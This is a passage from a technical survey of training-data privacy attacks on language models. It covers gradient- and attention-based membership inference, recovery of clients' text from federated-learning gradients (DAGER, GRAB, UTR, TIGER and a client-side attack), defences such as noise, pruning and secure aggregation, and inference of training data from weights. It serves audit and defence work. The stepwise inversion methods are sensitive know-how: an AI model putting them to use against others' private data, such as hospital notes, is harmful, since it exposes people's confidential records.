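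Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried a score that uses a gradient, and it beat a fixed loss threshold. On a simple classifier that told pictures of trucks from pictures of boats, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4%. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Their score was

$$-(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_0,x),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights of a second model trained on separate data. To a first approximation, this equals $\ell(\theta_0,x)-\ell(\theta,x)$, the difference between the two models' losses. The gain therefore probably came from adjusting for each picture's difficulty, which an auditor can do with losses alone. The score also doesn't work for separately trained neural networks, because two networks can do the same calculation with very different weights.

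### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

The assumption fits training that adds carefully tuned noise at every step and shrinks the learning rate towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent or a variant. These methods compute each step from a random batch of examples and keep the steps fairly large. Suri and colleagues worked out what this changes once training has settled near a minimum of the loss.

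Under the 2019 assumption, the final weights vary little in directions where the loss rises steeply and a lot in directions where it is flat. But the random batches in stochastic gradient descent add more noise in the steep directions. When the learning rate is small, the two effects roughly cancel, and the weights vary about equally in every direction. Two sets of weights with the same total loss are then no longer equally likely, and the one closer to the minimum is more likely. The auditor therefore needs gradients to estimate where the minimum would be with and without the candidate.

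For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and its loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$, so that training moves $\theta$ towards the average of the data. The auditor knows that the data included 2, 4 and 6, and wants to know whether it also included 10. $\theta$ should settle near 5.5 if it did and near 4 if it didn't.

- If the released weight is 5.5, the gradients of the three known numbers add up to 4.5, and the gradient of the 10 is −4.5. They cancel, so the 10 was probably in the data.
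- If the released weight is 4, the gradients of the three known numbers already cancel without the 10, so it was probably absent.

The inverse-Hessian attack that Suri and colleagues derived makes this comparison for models with many weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of $H$ converts it into an estimate of how far the data behind it would move the weights. Let $u=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x)$ for the candidate, and let $v=H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)$ for the other training records, where $L_0$ is their summed loss divided by the number of records $n$. Apart from some very small terms, the score is

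$$\frac{\ell(\theta,x)}{1+\mu}-\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{n}+2\,u\cdot v\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the momentum, a setting for how much of each step carries over into the next.

The product $u\cdot v$ is negative when the candidate and the other records pull the weights in opposite directions, which raises the score. The $\lVert u\rVert^2$ term sets how strong the opposition must be. If the pulls are exactly opposed, the bracket becomes negative once the other records' pull is more than half as strong as the candidate's. The loss term only corrects for the size of the training steps, so its plus sign doesn't mean a high loss is evidence of membership.

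Both parts of the bracket matter. On a set of shopping records, $\lVert u\rVert^2$ alone gave an AUC of 0.591 and $u\cdot v$ alone gave 0.704. Together they gave 0.779, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose to 17.6%, from at most 2.6% for either alone. Adding the loss raised the AUC only to 0.791.

The main experiments compared the attack with the raw loss and with LiRA, which used 127 reference models:

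| Data | Measure | Raw loss | LiRA | Inverse-Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | AUC | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| | True positives at 1% false positives | 1.0% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| MNIST-Odd (handwritten digits) | AUC | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| | True positives at 1% false positives | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | AUC | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |
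| | True positives at 1% false positives | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

The attack clearly outperformed LiRA on the shopping records, but LiRA did better on the digits. The two methods also flagged different records, agreeing on only 44% of members in a smaller version of the shopping data at a false positive rate of about 30%. An auditor who can run both may therefore learn more than from either alone.

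These models were tiny. The one for shopping records had about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. An approximation avoids storing the matrix, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the small model.

The attack also requires the auditor to know every other training record, and it does much worse without them. Suri and colleagues checked whether this knowledge explained its success by giving the same knowledge to two attacks that use only the loss. These reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra knowledge. Extra information can't hurt an ideal attack, so neither of the two attacks given that knowledge was close to the best that losses allow. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much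 the weights themselves contributed.

The method suits a developer that audits its own small model, because the developer has all the records and doesn't need to hold any back for reference models. An outsider with a downloaded language model can't use it.

### Gradients and attention in language models

Simpler gradient scores don't require the training data. The most common is the size of the gradient. As *ImpMIA* (2025) explains, training drives the gradients of members towards zero, so a small gradient suggests membership.

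Much of this information is already in the token probabilities. In the ferry example, "nine" had a probability of 0.05. The gradient with respect to the token scores at the model's last layer has a length of about 0.95 if the model spread the remaining probability thinly over many words, and about 1.34 if the model put all of it on one wrong word. Min-K%++ already uses that difference without computing a gradient. Anything new would have to come from the gradients with respect to the weights, which also depend on the activations.

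Early attempts to use these signals had poor results. Suri and colleagues note that a 2018 attack, which gave gradients and activations to a trained classifier, did not significantly outperform the loss. MoPe, which adds random noise to a language model's weights to estimate the curvature of the loss, did no better than guessing on CheckMIABench.

Two methods from 2026 have much better reported results. The first is Gradient Deviation Scores (GDS). In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach untrained LoRA matrices to the model and compute the gradient of one text's loss with respect to them, without changing any weights. They summarize each matrix's gradient in eight numbers, which describe how large it is, where its largest entries are, and how concentrated it is in a few of them. They expect members to have smaller and more concentrated gradients. This takes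 about one second per text on LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.07 seconds for the loss, which is still fast enough to be practical.

The second, *AttenMIA*, uses attention. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) measure how much the attention pattern changes from one layer to the next, and how much it changes when they delete or replace words in the text or put unrelated text in front of it. They argue that training on a text makes its attention pattern more focused and distinctive. They describe this as the first attack based on attention, although *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists a 2025 method, memTrace, that used attention patterns and hidden states.

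GDS and AttenMIA both train a classifier on texts whose membership is known. GDS uses 30% of the texts for this and AttenMIA uses 80%. The classifier can learn any difference between members and non-members, including differences unrelated to the language model's training, so matching the two groups is even more important than usual.

High scores on WikiMIA aren't clean evidence that gradients and internal signals add to the loss, because the benchmark's non-members are about later events than its members. GDS had an AUC of 0.96 on LLaMA-7B and identified 84% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Das and colleagues' blind classifier identified 94.7% without using a model, although it had more labelled texts to learn from. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted all mentions of years from the texts, the AUC of GDS fell to 0.84. The texts still contained names and events from 2023, so that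 score isn't clean evidence either. AttenMIA did even better on short WikiMIA texts, with an AUC of 0.996 on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but the same objection applies.

Both papers also report results on MIMIR, the benchmark drawn from the Pile. These are the AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, next to the best loss-based score in the same paper:

| Source | Best loss-based score | GDS | Best loss-based score | AttenMIA |
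|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| PubMed Central | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| GitHub | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

GDS offers almost no improvement over the loss-based scores here, even though its classifier learned from labelled examples and they did not. AttenMIA improves on them a lot, but its perfect score on GitHub is suspicious. The loss alone reaches 0.88 there, far higher than on well-matched texts, so the training and non-training texts probably differ in content.

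The GDS results for LLaMA-7B support this suspicion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 on DM Mathematics, a part of the Pile made up of computer-generated exercises. Meta did not list DM Mathematics among LLaMA's training sources. If LLaMA never trained on it, none of the texts were members, and the classifier must have separated the two groups by something other than membership.

Two other results also suggest that these classifiers detect differences in content. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the GDS classifier on excerpts from arXiv papers and tested it on WikiMIA, the AUC was only 0.66. Training on WikiMIA and testing on the arXiv excerpts gave 0.68. A general sign of familiarity should have carried over better. Zaree and colleagues ran AttenMIA on Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, and its AUC barely changed. They conclude that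 removing duplicates doesn't protect a model, but one would also expect this result if the classifier were detecting differences in content.

Zaree and colleagues also used AttenMIA to pick out memorized text among 14,000 passages that GPT-2 had generated. Across the 1,000 passages most similar to the true continuation and the 1,000 least similar, its scores correlated with that similarity at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best simpler score. But their two examples of success are an alphabetical list of countries and a website's standard footer, both of which a model can continue without having memorized a particular document.

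The result for general web pages, 0.71 against 0.54, is the best reason to test AttenMIA further, because the loss barely distinguishes those groups. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against attention as a signal. Four groups of attention features each contributed less than 0.003 to a classifier's performance, although diffusion models work differently from the models that Zaree and colleagues tested.

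### Changes after one gradient step

G-Drift changes the weights slightly and measures how the model responds. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, start with a question and its answer. They take one training step in the wrong direction, which makes the answer less likely, and then restore the original weights. Before and after the step, they record three numbers:

- the loss on the first token of the answer
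- that token's raw score
- the position of the model's last hidden state (its final activations) along a randomly chosen direction

A seventh number measures how far the hidden state moved. A simple classifier uses all seven to predict whether the pair was in the training data.

Three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the members to make sure the models memorized them. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.9998 across the models and three sets of questions. Each set had 500 members and 500 non-members, with a fifth held back for testing.

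Ranjan and colleagues describe the members and non-members as coming from the same distribution, but the non-members were either facts from after the model's training or questions with false answers. A model that had never trained on any of these pairs would still usually assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize true and familiar statements.

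The gradient step contributed little. Without the four measurements that depend on it, the AUC on the questions made from WikiMIA was still 0.95 for Llama, 0.988 for GPT-Neo and 0.991 for Gemma. The most useful feature was the position along the random direction, which has no obvious connection to membership but could easily reflect a question's topic.

It also isn't clear what the step is supposed to reveal. Members drift less than non-members according to the paper's abstract, but more according to its introduction. On average, the hidden state moved almost equally far for both groups (0.722 for members and 0.703 for non-members, on a scale from 0 to 1).

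One small comparison in the paper is closer to what an auditor needs. Ranjan and colleagues asked models where the Eiffel Tower is, in three wordings. The position along the random direction moved by about 0.985 in models that had trained on the answer and by 0.046 to 0.090 in models that had not. Using the same question removes any difference in content, but with only one question, we can't separate the effect of training on it from other differences between the models.

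### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would extend that comparison to thousands of texts:

1. Divide a pool of texts at random into halves A and B. Train one model on A and another on B, with the same settings.
2. Confirm that a blind classifier can't tell the halves apart.
3. Using the first model, train two classifiers on the same labelled texts. Give one everything that losses can provide, including every token's probability under the target and under reference models. Give the other the same information plus the gradient or attention features.
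4. Compare their true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate on new texts from both halves.
5. Apply both classifiers, unchanged, to the second model. Its members are the first model's non-members, so a classifier that detects membership should reverse its answers. One that detects content will give the same answers as before.

The third step matters because GDS, G-Drift and AttenMIA all compared a trained classifier with simple scores that were not trained on labelled texts. Some of the classifiers' advantage may come from the labels. The experiment also needs to be large. With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, which could hide a small improvement. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.004.

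A partial version is possible without training any models, because CheckMIABench already supplies randomly divided texts for Pythia. Loss-based scores are at 0.5 on these texts, so if AttenMIA reached 0.7, that would be strong evidence that attention adds information to the loss. A failure would be less informative, because the Pythia models may have retained too little of their training data for any test to detect.

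Fine-tuned models would be a fairer test of gradients and internal signals, since their training leaves more evidence. The signals would have to outperform Ilić and colleagues' method, which compares the fine-tuned model with its base model token by token and needs only probabilities. An auditor with limited time should therefore try that method first, if the base model is available, and collect more matched controls before computing gradients or attention features.

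## Recovering text from gradients shared during training

An auditor who computes gradients on a finished model has to supply the text. In federated learning, the central server instead receives gradients that the participating organizations computed from text it has never seen. Suppose that four hospitals want to fine-tune an open-weight model on their patients' notes. Each round of training has three steps:

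1. The server sends the current weights $\theta_t$ to every hospital (a "client").
2. Each client computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of its own notes and sends it back.
3. The server averages the gradients and updates the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient from client $j$, $c$ is the number of clients and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

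The notes stay in the hospitals, but whoever runs the server has the weights and every $g_j$. Recovering the notes from these is called gradient inversion. Most research assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator runs the training correctly but studies what the hospitals send. A dishonest operator could learn more by altering the weights the server sends out.

These gradients reveal far more than a released model because each one comes from so little text. A large model trains on thousands of times more text than its weights can store, but a federated update is much larger than the text used to compute it. One test batch in *DAGER* (2024), a paper on gradient inversion by Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, had 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total. Those tokens take about 6,100 bits to write down, or less than 1 KB, while the gradient from the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million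 numbers. The model also doesn't need to memorize the text, because a gradient depends on the batch even if the finished model retains no detectable trace of it.

### Why a gradient contains its input

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. During training, every output gets an error, which is the amount the loss would change if that output rose slightly. The gradient for a weight is the error of its output multiplied by its input.

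Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. If the input is $(1,2)$ and the errors are $(3,-1)$, the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows are multiples of the input, so the server can compute that the input lies on the line through the origin and $(1,2)$, even without knowing the errors. Before the first layer, the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers called an embedding, which anyone with the weights can look up. The server can therefore check which tokens have embeddings on that line, which rules out a token embedded as $(2,1)$ but keeps one embedded as $(1,2)$.

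With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such table per token, so every row is a mixture of the inputs. Normally, the inputs all lie in the span of the rows, which is the set of all possible mixtures of them. Suppose the batch also contains the token embedded as $(2,1)$, with errors $(1,1)$. The rows become $(5,7)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose span is the whole plane. Every token in the vocabulary now matches, so the server learns nothing from this check.

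Real models have many more dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, its hidden dimension. The 391 tokens in the test batch span a subspace of at most 391 dimensions, so the embedding of an unrelated token is very unlikely to fall inside it by chance.

The embedding table can reveal words more directly. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and training changes only the rows for tokens that the model read. After a step on "The ferry leaves at nine.", the gradient is non-zero only for "The", "ferry", "leaves", "at", "nine" and special tokens. The full stop is missing because the model only had to predict it. The server gets a list of words without their order, and with a larger batch it can't tell which words belong together.

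This gives an accurate list of tokens only if the model has separate tables for reading tokens and predicting them. GPT-2 and Gemma use one table for both, so prediction gives almost every row a non-zero gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. On a Pythia model, which has separate tables, they identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives. On GPT-2, they found 875 of 906, but only 21% of the tokens on their list were correct.

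### From gradient matching to exact recovery

The first attacks didn't use the span. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching, which starts from random data $x'$ and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the observed one:

$$\min_{x'}\ D\big(\nabla L(x';\theta),\,g\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two gradients. This works well for images, because a small change to a pixel makes a small change to the gradient. Text has no such small changes. The attacker has to adjust embeddings and then replace each one with the nearest real token. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, explain that this often finds the right words in the wrong order, because a token's identity affects its embedding more than its position does.

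TAG (2021) added the absolute differences between the gradients to the distance measure. LAMP (2022) alternated between matching gradients and trying new token orders, using a separate language model to favour fluent sentences.

Researchers usually score these attacks with ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words and ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the original text was "was the child running to the car?" and the attack produced "was running to the car the child?" With punctuation ignored, ROUGE-1 is 100 because the output contains every word of the original, and ROUGE-2 is 67 because it contains four of the six pairs.

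DAGER replaced matching with a search based on the span:

1. Compute the span of the gradient for one of the weight tables in the first attention layer.
2. Test every token in the vocabulary at every position, and keep those whose embeddings lie in the span.
3. Run each possible first token through the first layer, and check whether the result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient.
4. Extend the surviving beginnings by one token at a time, repeating the second-layer check, until nothing more fits.

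In the 32-sentence batch, the second step reduced about 50,000 possible first tokens to fewer than 300. The third step left exactly the 32 correct ones.

These are the scores on GPT-2 for short sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammar examples:

| Attack | ROUGE-1, one text | ROUGE-2, one text | ROUGE-1, eight texts | ROUGE-2, eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 7.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
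| LAMP | 73.3 | 43.3 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| DAGER | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Llama-2 7B, DAGER recovered batches of 128 texts with ROUGE-1 scores between 98.2 and 99.7, depending on the dataset. The texts were single sentences and short review snippets, mostly under 30 words. The model's hidden dimension of 4,096 limits how many tokens a batch can contain, and eight documents of 512 tokens would reach that limit. GPT-2 has a lower limit, and its ROUGE-1 score on film reviews fell from 98.0 with 32 texts to 2.8 with 64. Larger models leak more under this attack because their larger hidden dimensions allow more tokens per batch.

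The span check fails mainly when there are too many tokens, but it also fails when the gradients aren't precise enough. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) found that DAGER's score fell to zero when the gradients were stored in a common 16-bit format. The search is also much harder on models such as BERT, which read a text in both directions. The first word's representation then depends on all the other words, so the attacker can't confirm a text one token at a time. With eight film reviews on BERT, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score was 37.1.

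Clients often take several training steps and then send only the total change in their weights. DAGER can still recover most of the text, because the inputs to the first layer stay the same from step to step and so remain in the span of the total change. After ten passes through 16 reviews on GPT-2, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score was 95.4. The score fell to 84.2 at a learning rate five times higher, which changes the later layers more.

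### Attacks under practical training conditions

Two common training choices seemed likely to protect clients. One is freezing the embedding table, so it has no gradient. The other is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal values at each step to prevent overfitting. The server doesn't know which values the client switched off, so even the correct text gives a gradient that doesn't quite match the client's.

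GRAB, the attack by Feng and colleagues, estimates the dropout pattern along with the text and searches systematically for the best word order. On single CoLA sentences with BERT, its ROUGE-1 score was 86.4 without either protection. With both protections, it scored 87.7 when it estimated the dropout pattern and 76.9 when it did not.

Recovery scores fell as batches grew, to 54.9 with 32 texts and 39.7 with 128. The scores for large batches are probably somewhat too high, because Feng and colleagues compared each original with every recovered text and kept the best score, so one recovered sentence could count towards several originals. They also point out that GRAB can't confirm whether a recovered text is real.

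Many federated projects train only small modules added to a frozen model, to avoid exchanging billions of numbers every round. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked one such module, the bottleneck adapter, which compresses each token's representation and expands it again. Their attack, UTR, uses the adapter's biases, which are constants added to each output. The gradient for a bias is the error. In the earlier example, the server would see the error, 3, as well as the row $(3,6)$, and dividing the row by 3 gives the input $(1,2)$ exactly. A batch of several tokens gives mixtures of their inputs, so UTR applies a span check like DAGER's, then filters for grammar and meaning.

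With adapters that halved the hidden dimension, UTR scored 100 on all three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, in batches of up to 128 short texts. On GPT-2 Large, it also scored 100 for 128 CoLA sentences, but it scored zero on the other two datasets in batches of 64 or more. The width of the bottleneck limits how many tokens UTR can recover, so a narrower adapter leaks less.

UTR's advantage over earlier attacks is less certain. The UTR paper's scores for LAMP are identical to those in the DAGER paper, which were measured in training without adapters, so the researchers probably didn't rerun LAMP under the new conditions.

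A similar limit applies to LoRA, the more common way to train a few added weights. DAGER works only when a batch has fewer tokens than the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. At a high rank of 256, it scored about 95 on batches of four reviews. A low rank is not a dependable defence, however. *MineGrad* (2026) reports an attack that succeeds at a rank of 4, although it recovers more at higher ranks and from shorter texts.

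Longer texts are still harder to recover, but newer attacks do better on them. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes each one's gradient, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. In a test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, SOMP scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L and DAGER scored 31.6. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

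### Theft by another client

In the attacks described so far, the server sees each client's gradient separately. A client sees only the new weights after each round, but Shrikanth and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this can be enough. The client subtracts the new weights from the old ones and divides by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient $G$. It then removes its own contribution, $g_{\text{own}}$:

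$$R=\frac{cG-g_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

$R$ is the average gradient of all the other clients. It usually covers too many tokens for a span check, so the attack removes sentences from $R$ one group at a time. It lists the likely words from the embedding gradients and builds candidate sentences from them. A real sentence should have contributed to the gradients of all its words by about the same factor, so the attack keeps only candidates for which this holds. It then subtracts their gradients from $R$, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the process.

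In the main test, four other clients had each trained a small Pythia model on 32 film-review sentences. Together, the sentences had up to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. The attacking participant recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly in the first pass and 100 after seven more, with no false ones. By comparison, membership tests on a Pythia model that has finished training can do no better than guess whether it saw a text once.

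The paper's claim of 100% precision doesn't hold for longer texts. On company emails cut off at 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the sentences that the attack accepted were correct. The attack also works fully only on models like Pythia and GPT-J, in which the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer run in parallel. Most current models run them one after the other, and a reduced version of the attack is less precise on those models.

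Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER and SOMP recovered no complete sentences in any of their tests, even with few tokens. This is surprising because Li and Li found that DAGER perfectly reconstructed batches of four short reviews on GPT-J. One possible reason is that DAGER can't recover the last token of a text when the model is trained to predict the next token, so all of its results would fail a test that requires complete sentences. The new attack is probably still the strongest on large combined updates, but its lead over DAGER on small ones may come mostly from the scoring.

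### Larger batches and secure aggregation

Mixing more text into each update made recovery harder in all of these studies, without degrading the gradients. But a batch size that protects one model may not protect another. A batch of 64 short reviews stopped DAGER on GPT-2, but 128 did not stop it on Llama-2 7B. An auditor should compare the number of tokens in each update with the model's hidden dimension, or with the adapter width or LoRA rank if the clients train only added modules.

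Secure aggregation hides individual gradients from the server. Each client adds random numbers to its gradient, chosen so that they cancel out when the server adds the gradients together. The server can recover only the total, which is unchanged. The model therefore trains exactly as before, but the method requires extra communication and coordination.

For an attacker, a gradient combined across clients is much like the gradient of one larger batch. Feng and colleagues found that recovery was about the same whether the texts were split among five clients or held by one, and it was often slightly better with five. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack uses only a combined gradient, so its results also indicate what secure aggregation leaves exposed. It recovered 78% of 128 sentences and about 40% of 512 shorter ones, and recovery approached zero as the number of tokens grew further. Secure aggregation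 among a few clients with small batches may therefore protect them very little.

### Adding noise to gradients

A client can add random noise to its gradient before sending it. Very little noise is enough to stop DAGER, because the true embeddings no longer lie exactly in the span. TIGER tolerates more noise. While DAGER accepts or rejects each token, TIGER starts from a random embedding, gradually moves it closer to the spans of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real token. It tries 500 starting points for each position.

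Kalikman and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 4B, using passages of 16 tokens. They assumed that the attacker knew the number and length of the texts. These are TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores, where the noise level is the standard deviation of the random number added to each entry of the gradient:

| Noise level | One text | Two texts | Four texts | Eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
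| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero at every nonzero noise level. TIGER stayed above 70 at the highest level only for a single text, a restriction the paper's introduction omits.

The lowest scores may reflect very little real recovery. On a related Gemma model, LAMP scored 18.5 on eight passages of the same length without noise and 19.1 with noise. Adding noise did not lower the score, so most of LAMP's matches were probably common words that would appear in any text. TIGER's score of 19.4 is about the same as LAMP's.

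Kalikman and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma with various amounts of noise and found that its accuracy on a quiz about the training material hardly changed until the noise level exceeded 0.01. They tested the attack only up to 0.001, so a client could apparently add ten times as much noise as in the last row without making the model noticeably worse.

Feng and colleagues found that noise reduced performance much more on BERT. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.68 at a noise level of 0.002 and 0.25 at 0.05. GRAB still recovered a substantial part of the text at almost every level, and even the highest level was far too low for a meaningful guarantee of differential privacy. The noise levels in the two studies aren't comparable, because Feng and colleagues rescaled the gradients before adding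 noise. Anyone relying on noise has to measure both accuracy and text recovery on their own model.

In the tests of UTR, the server added noise after combining the clients' gradients. Enough noise stopped the attack, but Chen and colleagues report that it also made the model unusable. A curious server would still have received the gradients before adding the noise. To protect their gradients from the server, clients have to add noise before sending them, or use secure aggregation as well.

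### Pruning, clipping and frozen layers

Pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Its apparent success depends on whether the attack takes it into account:

| Share of entries removed | MCC of BERT | ROUGE-1, GRAB ignoring the pruning | ROUGE-1, GRAB allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.7 | 85.9 |

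The server can see which gradient entries are zero and leave them out of its comparison. With this change, GRAB recovered text about as well as it did without pruning, even when the client pruned enough to make the model much less useful. Pruning affected UTR more, with success at about 65% when 90% of entries were pruned and 25% when 99% were. A developer who tested pruning only against the unmodified attack would wrongly conclude that pruning was a nearly perfect defense.

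Clipping, which shrinks a gradient that is too large, had no effect on the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which still recovered 100 of the 128 sentences. Shrinking every entry by the same factor leaves the span and the relative contributions of the sentences unchanged. More dropout doesn't protect the text much either. When Feng and colleagues raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.4, BERT's MCC fell from 0.77 to zero, but GRAB still recovered a large part of the text.

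Freezing the embedding table is a better trade-off because, according to Feng and colleagues, it removes the word list without making the model less useful. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) notes that federated fine-tuning usually freezes it anyway. Freezing the table would probably stop the client's attack in its present form, since the attack relies on embedding gradients to list and check words. It doesn't stop DAGER, GRAB or TIGER, which use other layers. Placing a trainable adapter directly after the frozen table can also undo the benefit, because the adapter's inputs are then the embeddings. UTR uses this arrangement to find out which words a client's text contains.

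## Inferring training data by comparing or reading weights

An auditor can look for signs of what a developer trained a model on without having a particular text in mind. They can learn little from a single set of weights, but by comparing the weights from before and after fine-tuning, they can often identify the subject of the fine-tuning data, and sometimes specific facts in it.

### Rare strings in gpt-oss

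The norm of a token's row in the embedding table is the square root of the sum of the row's squared entries. In September 2025, an outside researcher plotted these norms for gpt-oss and found about 936 tokens with very low norms, centred on 2. The highest norms in the table were above 200.

The researcher's explanation was weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. If a token never occurs in the data, nothing pushes its row back up. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay strength $\lambda$, a row that starts with norm $n_0$ has shrunk after $t$ steps to

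$$n_0(1-\eta\lambda)^t.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ were 1/100,000, for example, 100,000 steps would reduce the norm to 37% of its starting value. Someone who knew the other settings could calculate the number of training steps from this reduction.

The low-norm tokens themselves reveal little about the data. Almost all of them are slots reserved for special markers, or stray bytes that ordinary text doesn't produce. The weight-decay explanation is also open to several objections:

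- Some developers exempt the embedding table from weight decay. An unused row could then have a low norm simply because it started small and never moved. The token would still be unused, but its norm would say nothing about the number of steps.
- If a model uses one table for both reading and predicting tokens, as GPT-2 does, prediction changes almost every row at every step, including those of unused tokens.
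- Obscure strings don't have low norms. Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had norms of about 195 to 213, not far below the 233 of "The". If they were unused, they should have shrunk like the others, and if norms tracked frequency, they should be far below "The".

The norms were more useful for choosing which strings to investigate. The researcher took the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five OpenAI models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. These models receive each phrase as a single token, so they can't work out its meaning from the characters and can translate it only if they learned it in training. The larger gpt-oss model was right all four times for 10 of the 49 entries in the published table, while none of the five models was ever right for 11 others.

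A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred somewhere in the training data, but it doesn't show where. Recognition correlated (0.45) with the number of search results on GitHub, where some projects list such phrases to block them. A wrong translation is weak evidence of absence, because the phrase may have occurred too rarely for the model to learn it. Three of the five models were versions of GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, so the open weights also helped the researcher investigate closed models.

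### Finding substitute data with SELECT

For an auditor who also has the base model, SELECT, the method by Morris and colleagues, searches public text for data that would have moved the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning did. It has four steps:

1. Gather public texts, such as 10,000 Wikipedia passages. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, use it to label them.
2. Compute each text's gradient at the base weights and at several points on a straight line from there to the fine-tuned weights. These points stand in for the checkpoints that the developer didn't publish. To save computation, use only the last layer and compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers.
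3. Choose the text whose gradient best matches the weight difference.
4. Keep adding whichever text brings the combined gradient closest to that direction, until there are 1,000.

In its simplest form, the method looks for a set of texts $B$ with a high value of

$$-\sum_{x\in B}\nabla L(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the base weights and $\theta_f$ the fine-tuned ones. The minus sign is there because training steps against the gradient.

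The combined direction matters because the best individual matches tend to resemble one another. Suppose that a model has two weights and fine-tuning moved both by the same amount, in the direction $(1,1)$. Two near-identical texts would each move the weights by $(2,1)$, and a third by $(0,1)$. The first two are better matches individually, but together they give $(4,2)$, which is still off course. One of them plus the third text gives $(2,2)$, which is exactly right. (Taken literally, the formula would favour the two near-identical texts, since each text adds a fixed amount whatever else is in the set. The code presumably compares directions instead.)

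Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories, encyclopedia entries into 14, and film reviews into two. They trained new models on the selected texts and measured their accuracy:

| Training data | News (AG News) | Encyclopedia (DBpedia) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random public texts | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Best individual matches | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
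| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Real fine-tuning data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

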